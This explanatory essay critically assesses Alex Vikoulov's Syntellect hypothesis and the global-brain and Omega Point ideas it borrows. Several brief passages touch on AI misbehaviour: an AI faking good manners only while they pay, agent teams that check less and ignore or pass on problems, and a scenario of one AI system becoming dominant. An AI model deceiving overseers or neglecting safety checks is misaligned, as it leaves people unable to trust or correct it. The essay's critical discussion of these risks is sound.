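# Alex Vikoulov's Syntellect Emergence, the global brain and the Omega Point

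## Vikoulov's work and the ideas it builds on

Alex M. Vikoulov is a Russian-American futurist who writes about the future of minds. His main claim is that people, AI systems and sensors, joined in one planetary network, will soon become a single conscious mind. He calls that mind the Syntellect and its arrival the Syntellect Emergence, or sometimes the Cybernetic Singularity. He has built a cosmology around this forecast, in which the universe evolves toward an Omega Point that is also its source. Most of these ideas came from other people, chiefly the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

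### The books and their reception

Vikoulov founded and runs Ecstadelic Media Group, the California company that publishes his books. The company also works in public relations and digital media, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile page, *Alex M. Vikoulov*. His central book, *The Syntellect Hypothesis: Five Paradigms of the Mind's Evolution*, came out in January 2019, and an expanded 525-page edition followed in January 2020. Its five parts cover the origin of mind (Noogenesis), human technology (Technoculture), the Cybernetic Singularity, cosmic expansion (Theogenesis) and a Universal Mind.

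*The Syntellect Hypothesis* is still the best text for judging Vikoulov's work, and much of what followed presents the same material in shorter books. *The Origins of Us: Evolutionary Emergence and the Omega Point Cosmology* appeared in April 2019 as the first of four short books, and again as an audiobook in 2025. Ecstadelic Media Group said in its press release, *The Origins of Us* (2019), that it had based the series on *The Syntellect Hypothesis* and adapted it for a general audience. A second series, The Cybernetic Theory of Mind (2020–2022), has five volumes whose titles match the five parts of *The Syntellect Hypothesis*. The company's catalogue now also includes *Temporal Mechanics* (2025), on the nature of time, and *SUPERALIGNMENT* (February 2026), on how to make sure that AI smarter than people shares human aims.

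The available praise for Vikoulov's book is promotional. It includes endorsements from futurists such as Zoltan Istvan, founder of the U.S. Transhumanist Party, and a foreword by Antonin Tuynman, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the title *Masterpiece*. Tuynman places the book in the tradition of Cosmism, an early twentieth-century Russian movement whose followers hoped to use technology to reach the stars and raise the dead. Vikoulov's publisher, Ecstadelic, also publishes Tuynman's books, with forewords by Vikoulov. A general web search turns up no independent reviews, only texts by Vikoulov, his publisher and his associates, though academic databases might contain some. Critics have written mostly about the older ideas he shares with better-known authors, so most of the objections relevant to his claims were made against other people's work and apply to him only where he holds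 the same idea.

Vikoulov thinks *The Syntellect Hypothesis* has aged well. In his anniversary post on the book in January 2026, he called the Syntellect "a working hypothesis under active experimental validation" but named no experiment.

### Teilhard's noosphere and Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a paleontologist as well as a priest, and he wanted one account that covered both fossils and God. He based it on the law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that as living things evolve more parts and more connections between them, their consciousness also rises. Heylighen (2011) explains in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that, on this view, the human brain is the most conscious biological system because its billions of neurons make it the most complex. In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard wrote that complexity and consciousness "vary simultaneously",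 but he gave no unit for either. The law is a pattern he saw in the history of life, and nobody could use it to calculate how conscious a given network should be.

He then applied it to humanity as a whole. Before humans, he argued, evolution only branched, each lineage spreading away from the others like the ribs of a fan. Human consciousness can turn back on itself, so a person not only knows, as an animal does, but also knows that he knows. People who can reflect in this way talk, copy one another and join together, so the human branches fold inward. The Earth is also round and finite, so a growing population is pushed closer together. The result is a layer of thought around the planet, in addition to the layer of living things, which Teilhard called the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind.

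He described the noosphere in anatomical terms. Its heredity consists of schools, libraries, laws and traditions, which pass on what chromosomes cannot. Its machinery is the world's tools, which now depend on one another so much that they tend toward a single mechanism. Its brain is humanity's thinking, linked by radio and television and sped up by the first electronic computers. He called this a "Brain of brains", but acknowledged that it differs importantly from an ordinary brain because each person thinks and a neuron does not. He also conceded that no superhuman centre of consciousness, related to people as the "I" is to brain cells, had yet appeared on Earth. He claimed only that minds working together had already produced ideas, such as the atom and evolution, that no one person could have produced alone.

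Teilhard extended his biological analogy even to mass unemployment, which alarmed the economists of his day but reassured him. He thought machines were releasing human energy from labour, much as automatic digestion leaves a body free to reason, and that the surplus would flow into research. He called putting the unemployed back into the machine "a biological absurdity". His argument offers little comfort to people out of work. It also shows a risk of his method, because almost anything that happens in a society can pass for healthy growth once the society is treated as an organism.

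The process ends at the Omega Point, Teilhard's name for the final union of minds toward which evolution converges. In the essay, he reaches it in two steps. First, humanity grows increasingly unanimous until its collective thought acquires a single focal point, which he said might take several million years. At that stage, the law has nothing left to combine. Second, he argued that a humanity able to foresee its own extinction would refuse to labour for nothing. He concluded that consciousness must break out of time and space toward an "ultra-center" where everything irreplaceable survives, which leads him to God. The second step is much weaker, because the fact that people would find total extinction unbearable does not show that an escape exists.

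Teilhard insisted that people keep their individuality in this union. He thought that lovers and members of good teams become more themselves by joining freely, and he expected the same on a planetary scale. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used "noosphere" in a more material sense, for the stage at which human reason becomes a geological force that reshapes the biosphere. Vikoulov sympathizes with Teilhard's view. In 2016, on the Ecstadelic Media Group site, he professed a belief in "evolution as a spiritual process leading to the Omega Point".

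### Heylighen's global brain

Teilhard could point to radio and a few early computers, while Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, could point to the internet. The philosopher Clément Vidal (2021), commenting on Teilhard's essay, called the global brain "almost synonymous" with the noosphere. Heylighen defines it in much plainer terms, as the collectively intelligent network that the world's people form together with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. Nobody controls this network, and its decisions, solutions and discoveries come from the interactions among all its parts.

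Heylighen sorts the earlier versions of the idea by their guiding image. Organicists treat society as a living body, comparing factories to digestive organs and roads to arteries. Herbert Spencer developed this comparison at length in the nineteenth century, but he thought it failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in one part of an animal but spread among all the members of a society. Encyclopedists want a store of all human knowledge, open to everyone. In 1935 Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science, imagined anyone being able to read any document on a screen from an armchair, and H. G. Wells soon afterwards proposed a "world brain" in the form of a permanent encyclopaedia. Emergentists expect a new level of consciousness to arise. They include Teilhard and Peter Russell, the British author who coined the phrase "global brain". Vikoulov also fits in this group, though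 he often uses organicist language.

Heylighen criticized all three camps. He argued that organicists overlook conflict and encyclopedists trust too much in rational planning. Emergentists, he wrote, seem to suffer from "wishful thinking", as if more communication were enough to produce a global brain. He cited the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, who expected a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like water freezing, once a system has enough components in fast enough contact. The brain supposedly had ten billion neurons, and the Earth would soon have nearly ten billion people. Heylighen called this a coarse analogy and noted that the usual estimate for the brain is closer to a hundred billion neurons, so the numbers don't match. Vikoulov also speaks of a phase transition, so the objection applies to him wherever he relies on numbers alone.

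Heylighen replaces the numbers with the metasystem transition, an idea from the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin. In such a transition, separate units come under a new, higher level of control and begin to work as one system, as single cells did when they formed multicellular organisms. Turchin predicted that people would make the same kind of transition by connecting their nervous systems directly. He titled his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science* in tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

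The obstacle is the free rider, a member that takes the benefits of cooperation and contributes nothing. Biologists regard these transitions as rare because each one needs controls against free riders, and Heylighen concluded in 2011 that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism". He and the social scientist Donald Campbell had earlier proposed a remedy. They argued that where people communicate closely and imitate one another, a free rider is alone and comes under heavy pressure to conform, and groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest. Heylighen called this solution preliminary, and it is not obvious that what works in a village would also work among billions of strangers.

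About the web he had something more concrete to offer. In the 1990s he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would let it learn from its users. They took as their model Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which two neurons that fire in close succession strengthen their connection. Heylighen sets out the procedure in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*:

1. Every link between two pages carries a weight.
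2. When one user opens both pages within a short interval, the system raises that weight, or creates a link if none exists.
3. Each page shows only the suggested links above a minimum weight, so suggestions that readers neglect drop out, while the author's own links stay.

If readers of a page on malaria often pass through a page on insects to reach one on bed nets, the malaria and bed net pages repeatedly appear close together in their visits. A direct link then forms without an editor's decision, and later readers skip the insect page. Heylighen adds a rough equivalent of thinking, in which a program activates the pages that interest a user and passes the activation along the links in proportion to their weights. This lets it find relevant documents that contain none of the user's search words.

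The scheme is easy to implement on one server, but across the whole web it would need a standard that every server accepts. Heylighen expected technical, economic and political difficulties in getting one. The scheme makes a network more useful, but it gives no reason to think the network feels anything. Heylighen defines feelings by function, as a goal-seeking system's reactions to help or hindrance, and in that sense he attributes them to the global brain. Self-awareness, he wrote, would require the algorithms to monitor their own workings, which they did not do.

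In *Evolution of the Mind*, Vikoulov (2016) opens his passage on the planetary superorganism with an epigraph from Heylighen about a singularity whose intelligence is "distributed across all people and artifacts". He took it, with small changes, from the abstract of Heylighen's *Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013). Heylighen gives the global brain "divine" attributes in a deliberately practical sense. Omniscience means knowing everything needed to solve our problems, and omnipotence means supplying any product or service at negligible cost. Vikoulov's quotation ends at the word "attributes" and leaves out the dangers listed later in the abstract: failures that cascade through an over-connected network, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, a decay of human abilities, and a backlash against rapid change.

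Vikoulov borrows more than the epigraph. In the same passage, he says that complex systems "such as chemical networks, ecosystems, or societies" evolve toward coherence and interdependence as their subsystems adapt to one another. Heylighen's *The Global Superorganism* (2007) contains nearly the same sentence, with the same three examples in the same order.

In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), from the collection that also printed *Return to Eden?*, a commentator agreed that a benevolent global brain running the world was plausible, but saw no strong argument that it was more likely than a disaster in which a single AI system became dominant first.

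### Kurzweil's Singularity

Heylighen describes the coming intelligence as distributed over a network, whereas Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google, starts from the individual brain. A technological singularity usually means a period of change so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses the word for a particular event in which people extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", merge with AI, and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

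He bases this expectation on the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005, after inflation, which means the amount doubled about every seventeen months. These figures support his claim about the price of computing, but the merger also depends on nanotechnology that can connect a living brain to the cloud, and they don't measure progress on that.

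Kurzweil has also extended the law to progress in general. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or roughly 20,000 years. The estimate depends on this doubling, but "progress" has no agreed unit comparable to computations per dollar.

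Kurzweil has long held that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he puts the Singularity at around 2045. He keeps both dates in his 2024 book. In an interview about the book with Science Friday, he said computers would probably reach human-level intelligence early, and said of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction".

Kurzweil divides evolution into six epochs according to where information is stored: in atoms, in DNA, in brains, in technology, in the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally throughout the universe. The fifth epoch begins with the Singularity. In the sixth, which he titles "The Universe Wakes Up", a mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads outward from Earth until matter and energy everywhere are full of intelligent processes. Vikoulov cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by name and takes another epigraph from his chapter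 on the epochs.

His main borrowings are these:

- From Teilhard, the noosphere, the tie between complexity and consciousness, and the Omega Point as evolution's destination.
- From Heylighen, the global brain and the global superorganism, with intelligence spread across people and machines and not held in one AI system.
- From Turchin, probably by way of Heylighen, the comparison between people joining a planetary mind and cells joining a body.
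- From Kurzweil, accelerating returns, a merger with machines within decades, and the later spread of intelligence through the universe.

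## The claim that humans and AI will become one mind

Vikoulov's forecast starts from a comparison with the history of life. Single cells once joined to form bodies, and he thinks that people, AI systems and sensors are now joining to form one planetary organism. In *The Syntellect Emergence* (2016), he writes that the whole human-machine civilization will eventually "feel like one nerve". His glossary, *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward* (2019), defines the change as a phase transition to self-awareness, which happens when the "intellectual synergy" of a system's parts reaches "threshold complexity". As an argument, the claim has four premises:

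1. Life has already made a jump of this kind, from single-celled organisms to many-celled ones.
2. Humans, AI systems and sensors are becoming as tightly linked as the cells of a body.
3. Past some level of complexity, such a network becomes aware of itself, or "wakes up".
4. What wakes up is one conscious subject, and not just a very capable network.

Biologists accept that cells formed bodies. The claim that the planet is becoming connected in a similar way is partly true, since billions of people are online and many of them use AI, but unlike cells in a body, people can disconnect. The harder claims are that this network will become conscious and that it will be a single mind, and neither follows from good connections alone.

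In *Evolution of the Mind*, Vikoulov calls the awakening a "clearly defined testable prediction". He predicts that you will talk to your AI assistant as if to another human, find that it passes "your own Turing Test", and realize that it could be an "embodied Syntellect". A Turing test measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation, and AI has already passed versions of it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute text chats picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. This is evidence that a program can pass for a person, but not that a mind made of everybody exists.

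### The route and the dates

Vikoulov expects the first stages of the Syntellect Emergence to take place in virtual reality, where people will share recordings of their sensations and feel what someone else felt. The next step is the exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain in the cloud. Live Forever Club's *Alex Vikoulov summarises his Syntellect Hypothesis* (2020) describes it as a third, non-biological hemisphere that communicates with the two biological ones. Artificial parts would then replace neurons a few at a time over decades, until the whole mind runs on something other than a brain. He expects this to be fairly seamless because the global brain will already know people better than they know themselves.

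His texts give these dates:

- **2030:** brains connected to the cloud.
- **About 2035:** mind uploading through gradual replacement of neurons.
- **The end of the 2030s:** human thinking that is "almost entirely non-biological".
- **About 2045:** the Syntellect Emergence, if the exponential trend in information technology continues.
- **Mid-century:** mind transfer for billions of people.

He attributes the predictions about cloud-linked brains and non-biological thinking to "surveyed experts" but names no survey. The texts also give different dates for the first successful uploads. The glossary reports a projection of 2030 by "some futurists", five years before the date in *Evolution of the Mind*.

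The 2030 deadline is now about four years away, and brain interfaces are nowhere near meeting it. Implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, mostly in small trials. Neuralink, the best-known maker, had about twenty people in its trials in January 2026. Its implant records through roughly a thousand electrodes, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Links between one brain and another are cruder still. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, Linxing Jiang and colleagues had groups of three play a game like Tetris. Two players could see where the falling block had to go, and a computer used electrodes on their scalps to read whether each wanted to rotate it. A magnetic pulse then passed each answer to the third player, who could not see the target and perceived a flash of light for "yes". The groups chose correctly about 81 percent of the time. Each message carried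 only one bit, so speaking would have worked better.

Nobody has replaced a living person's neurons one by one with artificial ones. AI has advanced much faster than brain implants, so the machines Vikoulov forecasts may well arrive on time without the implants needed to connect people to them.

### What he concludes about AI risk

Vikoulov concludes that if people and machines are becoming one being, there is little reason to fear the machines as rivals, and he wants everyone to give up the "US vs. THEM" mindset. He thinks the opportunities of advanced AI outweigh its existential risks. In *Evolution of the Mind*, he called those risks "overblown" and blamed the exaggeration on populism and people who profit from fear. He says the awakened planetary mind would solve most of today's hard problems and "closely monitor us for our own sake", but he doesn't explain who would monitor it.

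In the same essay, Vikoulov predicts that AI systems, our "mind children", may become harder to understand and control. He also predicts that some people will retire under their care, and that *Homo sapiens* will undergo a swift "pseudo-extinction" as its members turn into something else. He compares this to a generation gap, but many safety researchers would describe much of it as a loss of control.

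He does propose safeguards. Under his AGI Naturalization Protocol, developers would put an AI through a simulated human life, so that it acquires ethics and "generally civilized manners". The obvious worry is that the AI would learn what good manners look like and display them only while they paid. In *SUPERALIGNMENT*, his 2026 book, he sets out three approaches that he expects to converge. Ecstadelic Media Group names them in its description of the book:

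- **Ethical-Emotional Alignment**, which by its name would give AI moral values and something like feelings.
- **Control-Based Alignment**, which would restrain what AI can do.
- **Merge-Based Alignment**, which would join AI to people.

The publisher's description treats existential risk as a real possibility, so the tone has changed since 2016. But the predicted outcome is still the Syntellect, and merging is the approach that fits it best. Lifeboat Foundation's *Evolutionary Emergence* says humans "must merge with synthetic intelligence" to survive, because population growth and resource use cannot continue as they are.

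Merging with AI is a poor safeguard if AI becomes dangerous before the necessary interfaces exist, which now looks like the more likely order. Merging also doesn't guarantee that both parties want the same things. One could still act against the other, just as one holder of a joint bank account can empty it.

### Whether the awakening would be a phase transition

Physicists use "phase transition" for a change they can measure. Water at normal pressure, for example, turns from liquid to solid when its temperature falls to 0°C. Vikoulov gives no unit for intellectual synergy, no value for threshold complexity and no way to measure the self-awareness he says will follow. In his anniversary post of January 2026, he wrote that history "starts behaving more like a phase transition", but again gave no quantity to measure.

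Random networks show what a proper threshold looks like. Take a very large number of people and link pairs of them at random, so that each person has c links on average. Let S be the share of people in the largest cluster, where everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of links. A person is outside that cluster only if none of their links leads into it, and the chance of that works out at e^(−cS). So:

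S = 1 − e^(−cS)

With fewer than one link per person, the only solution is S = 0, so even the largest cluster is a negligible share of the whole. Just past one link per person, a giant cluster appears, and S rises to about 0.18 at 1.1 links, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. In a world of eight billion people, going from 0.9 to 1.1 links per person would take about 800 million new links and would join many small groups into one cluster of about 1.4 billion people.

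So a network can come together suddenly even when its links grow slowly, and Vikoulov is right about that. But the equation only describes who can reach whom, which isn't enough to show that they will share a mind. Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate what share of a population a disease will eventually infect, with c as the number of people each case would infect at the start.

Humanity also passed this threshold some time ago. In 2011 Johan Ugander and colleagues studied Facebook's 721 million active users and found that 99.91 percent of them belonged to a single connected cluster. If connection were enough, a single mind should have emerged by then. A defender of Vikoulov could reasonably answer that the links must also be fast and rich enough, but would then need to specify how fast and how rich.

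Mayer-Kress's earlier version did give a number, ten billion units. Heylighen called it a coarse analogy and complained that it left open "precisely how and why" a new level of organization would emerge. The brain gives another reason to distrust such counts, since the organization of its neurons evidently matters more to consciousness than their number. Roughly four-fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, yet a few people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious.

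### Whether people can join as cells did

In *Evolution of the Mind*, Vikoulov argues that because all life descends from a single cell, it has always been "a single total organism". But lions and zebras share that ancestor, and lions still eat zebras, so organisms can be related and compete.

Bodies hold together because evolution produced ways to stop their cells from competing. This is an example of what biologists call a major evolutionary transition, in which separate units become parts of a new, larger individual. Each transition has to overcome the problem of free riders, which benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. In *Reintroducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to modern evolutionary science* (2023), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson explains how this happens through multilevel selection, natural selection that acts on individuals and groups at the same time.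 Selfish members do better than cooperative ones within a group, but cooperative groups do better than other groups.

A made-up example shows how the two have opposite effects. Suppose each member of a group has one offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in the group, but cooperators have 0.2 fewer. Of two groups of 100, one starts with 80 cooperators and the other with 20.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
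|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per free rider | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 244 (79%) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the more cooperative group grows so much faster. This gain lasts only if groups keep competing or re-forming, since free riders would otherwise eventually take over each group. A transition happens when a group evolves controls on free riders strong enough to make selection between groups the main force.

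Even bodies never completely suppress cheating among their cells. Wilson describes cancer as literally cheating, because a cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the society of cells it lives in. Cancers are fairly rare early in life only because selection among whole organisms, over hundreds of millions of years, produced many defences against them. Moral rules and punishment play a similar role in human groups. Wilson thinks our ancestors became far more cooperative than chimpanzees once they could gang up on bullies, and that larger societies, including religions and nation states, later grew in competition with one another.

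This is a difficulty for the idea of a planetary organism. Earth has no rival planets to outcompete, and there was no population of planets from which selection could have picked the cooperative ones. In the table's terms, Earth is like Group A with no other groups, so its cooperators can only lose ground. AI systems do face selection, but companies and customers choose them by how well they serve their buyers, not by how well they serve the planet.

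Wilson is sympathetic to Teilhard and wants a global superorganism. He thinks people would have to build it by deliberate cultural selection, trying out different practices, judging them by how well they serve the whole Earth and copying those that work. He points to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied groups that share forests, fisheries and pastures. The successful groups tended to make decisions together, monitor behaviour and punish cheats, gently at first and then more severely. "None of this will happen by itself," he writes. Vikoulov, by contrast, calls the Syntellect Emergence "a cosmic necessity".

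The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in a reply to Wilson, doubted that even deliberate selection would work. Engineers assemble a machine from parts and switch it on once it is finished, but an organism must keep functioning while its parts develop out of one another. Deacon thought we should use our knowledge of evolution to prevent "a superorganism that we would not want to be part of". Vikoulov gives that possibility little attention.

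Heylighen reviews several replies to the free-rider problem. He and Campbell relied on conformist pressure, by which a majority pushes a lone cheat into line. But conformity can enforce bad rules as easily as good ones, so they fall back on competition between groups to favour the good ones. The Australian evolutionist John Stewart argued that whoever controls a group eventually gains from making it cooperate. A warlord may seize a community to rob it, then find that he needs the community to thrive, and so set up courts and police. But Stewart's warlord learns this because rival warlords might push him aside, and a ruler of the whole planet would have no such rivals. Such a ruler might still prefer a rich planet to a poor one, so the argument keeps some force.

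Heylighen's best reply is that people keep their knowledge when they share it, and many who write online get feedback or reputation in return. Free riders therefore do little damage to a shared encyclopaedia. This is a good reason to expect the global brain to keep growing as a common memory, but the argument doesn't apply to land, money or computing power, which people lose when others take them.

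Vikoulov hopes that shared virtual experience will bring "an unprecedented level of empathy, altruism". It might help, but knowing exactly how someone feels also makes it easier to con them.

Groups of AI agents provide some evidence on both sides. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Agents can therefore solve hard problems together, but linking them can also make them behave worse. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks on which teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent. They traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, since agents in teams checked less and more often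 ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably do so. In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served them all.

### Collective intelligence and collective consciousness

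If the network learned to cooperate and solved every problem put to it, it would have collective intelligence, the ability of a group to work out what its members could not work out alone. Collective consciousness would mean that the group itself, in this case the planet, has experiences. A group can have the first without the second. A chess club, for example, can play better than any of its members without having experiences of its own.

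The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has given the best argument that a group could nevertheless be conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he starts from the materialist view that consciousness depends on how matter is organized. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that strange aliens could be. He imagines one alien species whose thinking is spread over detachable limbs, and another whose heads contain millions of insects in place of neurons. If these aliens could be conscious, it is hard to exclude the United States. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country as a whole monitors itself, defends its borders and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good, principled reason to deny that the country is conscious, though he doesn't insist that it is.

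This helps Vikoulov's case by making a conscious group seem less absurd, but it also undermines his story of an awakening. The United States would have become conscious without brain implants or advanced AI, and without its citizens noticing. People inside a planetary mind might never "feel like one nerve". In a passage Heylighen quotes from *The Island of the Fay* (1841), Edgar Allan Poe similarly imagined an Earth-sized being as unaware of us as we are of the microbes in our bodies.

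Vikoulov, who is not a materialist, believes in one universal consciousness that can fill any "sufficiently integrated network", so for him the issue is whether the network is integrated enough. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a measure of integration, but his theory also holds that when systems that could be conscious overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. This hurts Vikoulov's case. Under that rule, a planetary mind could exist only if the links between people became more integrated than the links inside each brain, and its members would then stop being conscious in their own right.

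Vikoulov bases his claim that minds will merge on the work of the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who defines a "conscious agent" mathematically and shows that two interacting agents together also satisfy the definition. Hoffman's example is the brain, whose halves seem to become two separate minds when surgeons cut the connection between them. Researchers still dispute how separate those minds are. Even if Hoffman is right about the brain, about 200 million nerve fibres connect its intact halves, and nothing comparable connects two people. And if any two interacting agents form a new mind, two strangers in conversation already do, so the Syntellect would not need to cross a threshold to emerge.

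In *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021), Heylighen and Shima Beigi found that global communication remains fragmented. People online have many separate conversations, and most of what any one group knows or cares about never reaches the rest.

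## The Omega Point as the end and the source of the universe

In *The Origins of Us*, Vikoulov argues that the whole universe is developing into a single mind, and that this mind also produced the universe. He sees the planetary mind as an early stage of this development. He summarized the argument in an essay that Ecstadelic Media Group published in March 2025. He gave more of his reasons in an earlier essay, adapted from his short book *Theology of Digital Physics* (2019), on the Alpha Point (his name for the Big Bang) and the Omega Point.

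### The argument of *The Origins of Us*

Vikoulov begins with informational realism, the view that reality consists of information rather than particles or fields. On this view, life began when chemistry crossed a threshold in how it handled information. DNA let information copy itself, nervous systems let animals learn and anticipate, and language and technology let people start directing their own evolution. He expects this progression to continue through the noosphere until all minds and knowledge converge in a Universal Mind, which he also calls the Omega Singularity.

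Vikoulov writes that the Omega Point is also the "source from which all timelines, including our own, are projected". The Big Bang would then be a "boot-up moment" in a simulation that the Omega Point runs.

The middle of this argument is mostly ordinary natural history, and few biologists would deny that a chimpanzee processes more information than a bacterium. The beginning and the end are much more doubtful. Physicists can describe a great deal in terms of information, but that doesn't show that the things they describe are made of information. Vikoulov writes that there is "no good counterargument to the digital ontology", yet Tipler (2007), one of the physicists he relies on, offers one in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*. Tipler points out that the basic equations of physics describe quantities that vary continuously, and concludes that the continuum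 is more fundamental than whole numbers, which is the opposite of what a digital ontology claims.

The simulation claim doesn't follow from the earlier steps either. Even if our descendants could simulate whole universes, that would not show that ours is a simulation, let alone that the simulator grew out of it. Vikoulov knows of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that simulators might themselves live in simulations, possibly through many levels. He gives "a significantly higher probability" to an Omega Point that creates itself, but he doesn't say how he arrived at that estimate. A loop of this kind need not contradict itself, but explaining each part by another part leaves the existence of the whole loop unexplained.

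### Two meanings of "Omega Point"

Vikoulov also uses "Omega Point" for an event on Earth. In the earlier essay, he equates Teilhard's Omega Point with the Cybernetic Singularity, calls it "the Omega Point of *Homo sapiens*" and says it is "merely years away". Elsewhere in the same essay, he uses the term for the mind that projects every possible universe. He separates the two when he predicts a series of further singularities between the Syntellect Emergence and the Omega Singularity, but the shared name makes it easy to treat progress toward one as progress toward the other.

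If brain implants connected a billion people and they all reported being one person, that would be strong evidence for the Syntellect, but it would not be evidence about what caused the Big Bang.

A universal mind would also face greater physical obstacles than a planetary one. A signal can travel halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so the parts of a planetary mind could communicate quickly. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, no signal from here will ever reach some galaxies, and it is hard to see how they could join a universal mind.

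### Whether everything possible must happen

Vikoulov expects the Omega Singularity mainly because he believes that "given enough time, whatever is possible will inevitably happen." He sees no known limit on how much of the universe could organize itself into conscious systems. He concludes that a universal mind is possible and must therefore exist somewhere in our future.

The principle works for dice. If an event has a fixed 1 percent chance of happening in each age of the universe, the chance that it still hasn't happened after 500 ages is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. But the principle fails if the chance falls fast enough. Let the chance be 1/4 in the first age, 1/8 in the next, 1/16 in the one after that, and so on forever, with each age independent of the others. The probability that the event never happens is:

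3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × 31/32 × … ≈ 0.58

Although the event could happen in any of infinitely many ages, it probably never does. Because the chances are independent, the event is certain only if they add up to infinity or one of them is 1, and here they add up to 1/2.

The chances of a universal mind forming could realistically fall over time. In a universe that expands forever, stars burn out, usable energy becomes scarcer and galaxies lose contact with one another, so a civilization that hasn't organized the cosmos early will find it harder to do so later.

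The principle that everything possible must happen also supports the opposite conclusion. It is possible that all intelligent life dies out for good before it builds a universal mind. By this principle, that must happen too, and then the universal mind never arrives.

### Strominger's expanding universe

Vikoulov cites physicists to support his cosmology, including Andrew Strominger of Harvard for the idea that the universe originates in the future. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Does the Universe Have a Purpose?* lists Strominger among the scientists who refined the Omega Point theory.

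The claim's source is Strominger's 2001 paper *The dS/CFT Correspondence*, which proposed that a theory of gravity in de Sitter space could describe the same thing as a conformal field theory that contains no gravity and applies only to the boundary of that space. Physicists use de Sitter space as a model of a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating.

Later that year, in *Inflation and the dS/CFT Correspondence*, Strominger extended the proposal to the real universe and placed the boundary in the infinite future. Moving forward in time in the theory of gravity then corresponds to seeing finer detail in the boundary theory, so the early universe is like a blurred copy of a photograph whose full-resolution original lies in the infinite future. He wrote that this "in a sense" puts the origin of the universe in the infinite future, because all its degrees of freedom, the independent quantities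 needed to describe it, appear only there. In his scheme, their number varies as the inverse square of the expansion rate. That rate falls by a factor of about 10^52 between the universe's first burst of expansion and the far future, so their number rises by a factor of about 10^104.

None of this concerns a mind. A system can have an enormous number of degrees of freedom without being able to think, and a tank of gas is one example. Strominger doesn't mention consciousness or intelligence when he extends the theory to our universe, but Vikoulov reports that Strominger places the origin of the universe in "the infinite ultra-intelligent future".

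He also credits Strominger with the idea that entropy grows from one bit at the Big Bang to about 10^10^123 bits at the Omega Point. Strominger did imagine an early stage with no degrees of freedom, which is close to the first figure. The second figure seems to confuse the number of bits with the number of states they can be in. Tipler, following Roger Penrose, gives 10^123 bits as an upper limit on the information in the visible universe today, and 10^10^123 as the number of different states that many bits could be in. In the same way, a memory of 10 bits has 1,024 possible states.

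Strominger presented his proposal as a conjecture. He said that his understanding of it was incomplete and that physicists had no worked example of quantum gravity in de Sitter space on which to test it. *Unitarity at Infinity and Topological Holography* adds that de Sitter space may eventually decay and collapse, in which case the future boundary may not exist. This matters for Vikoulov because the argument he cites next requires a collapse.

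### Tipler's collapsing universe

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argues in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that the known laws of physics require intelligent life to survive until the universe collapses into a single point, which he calls the Omega Point.

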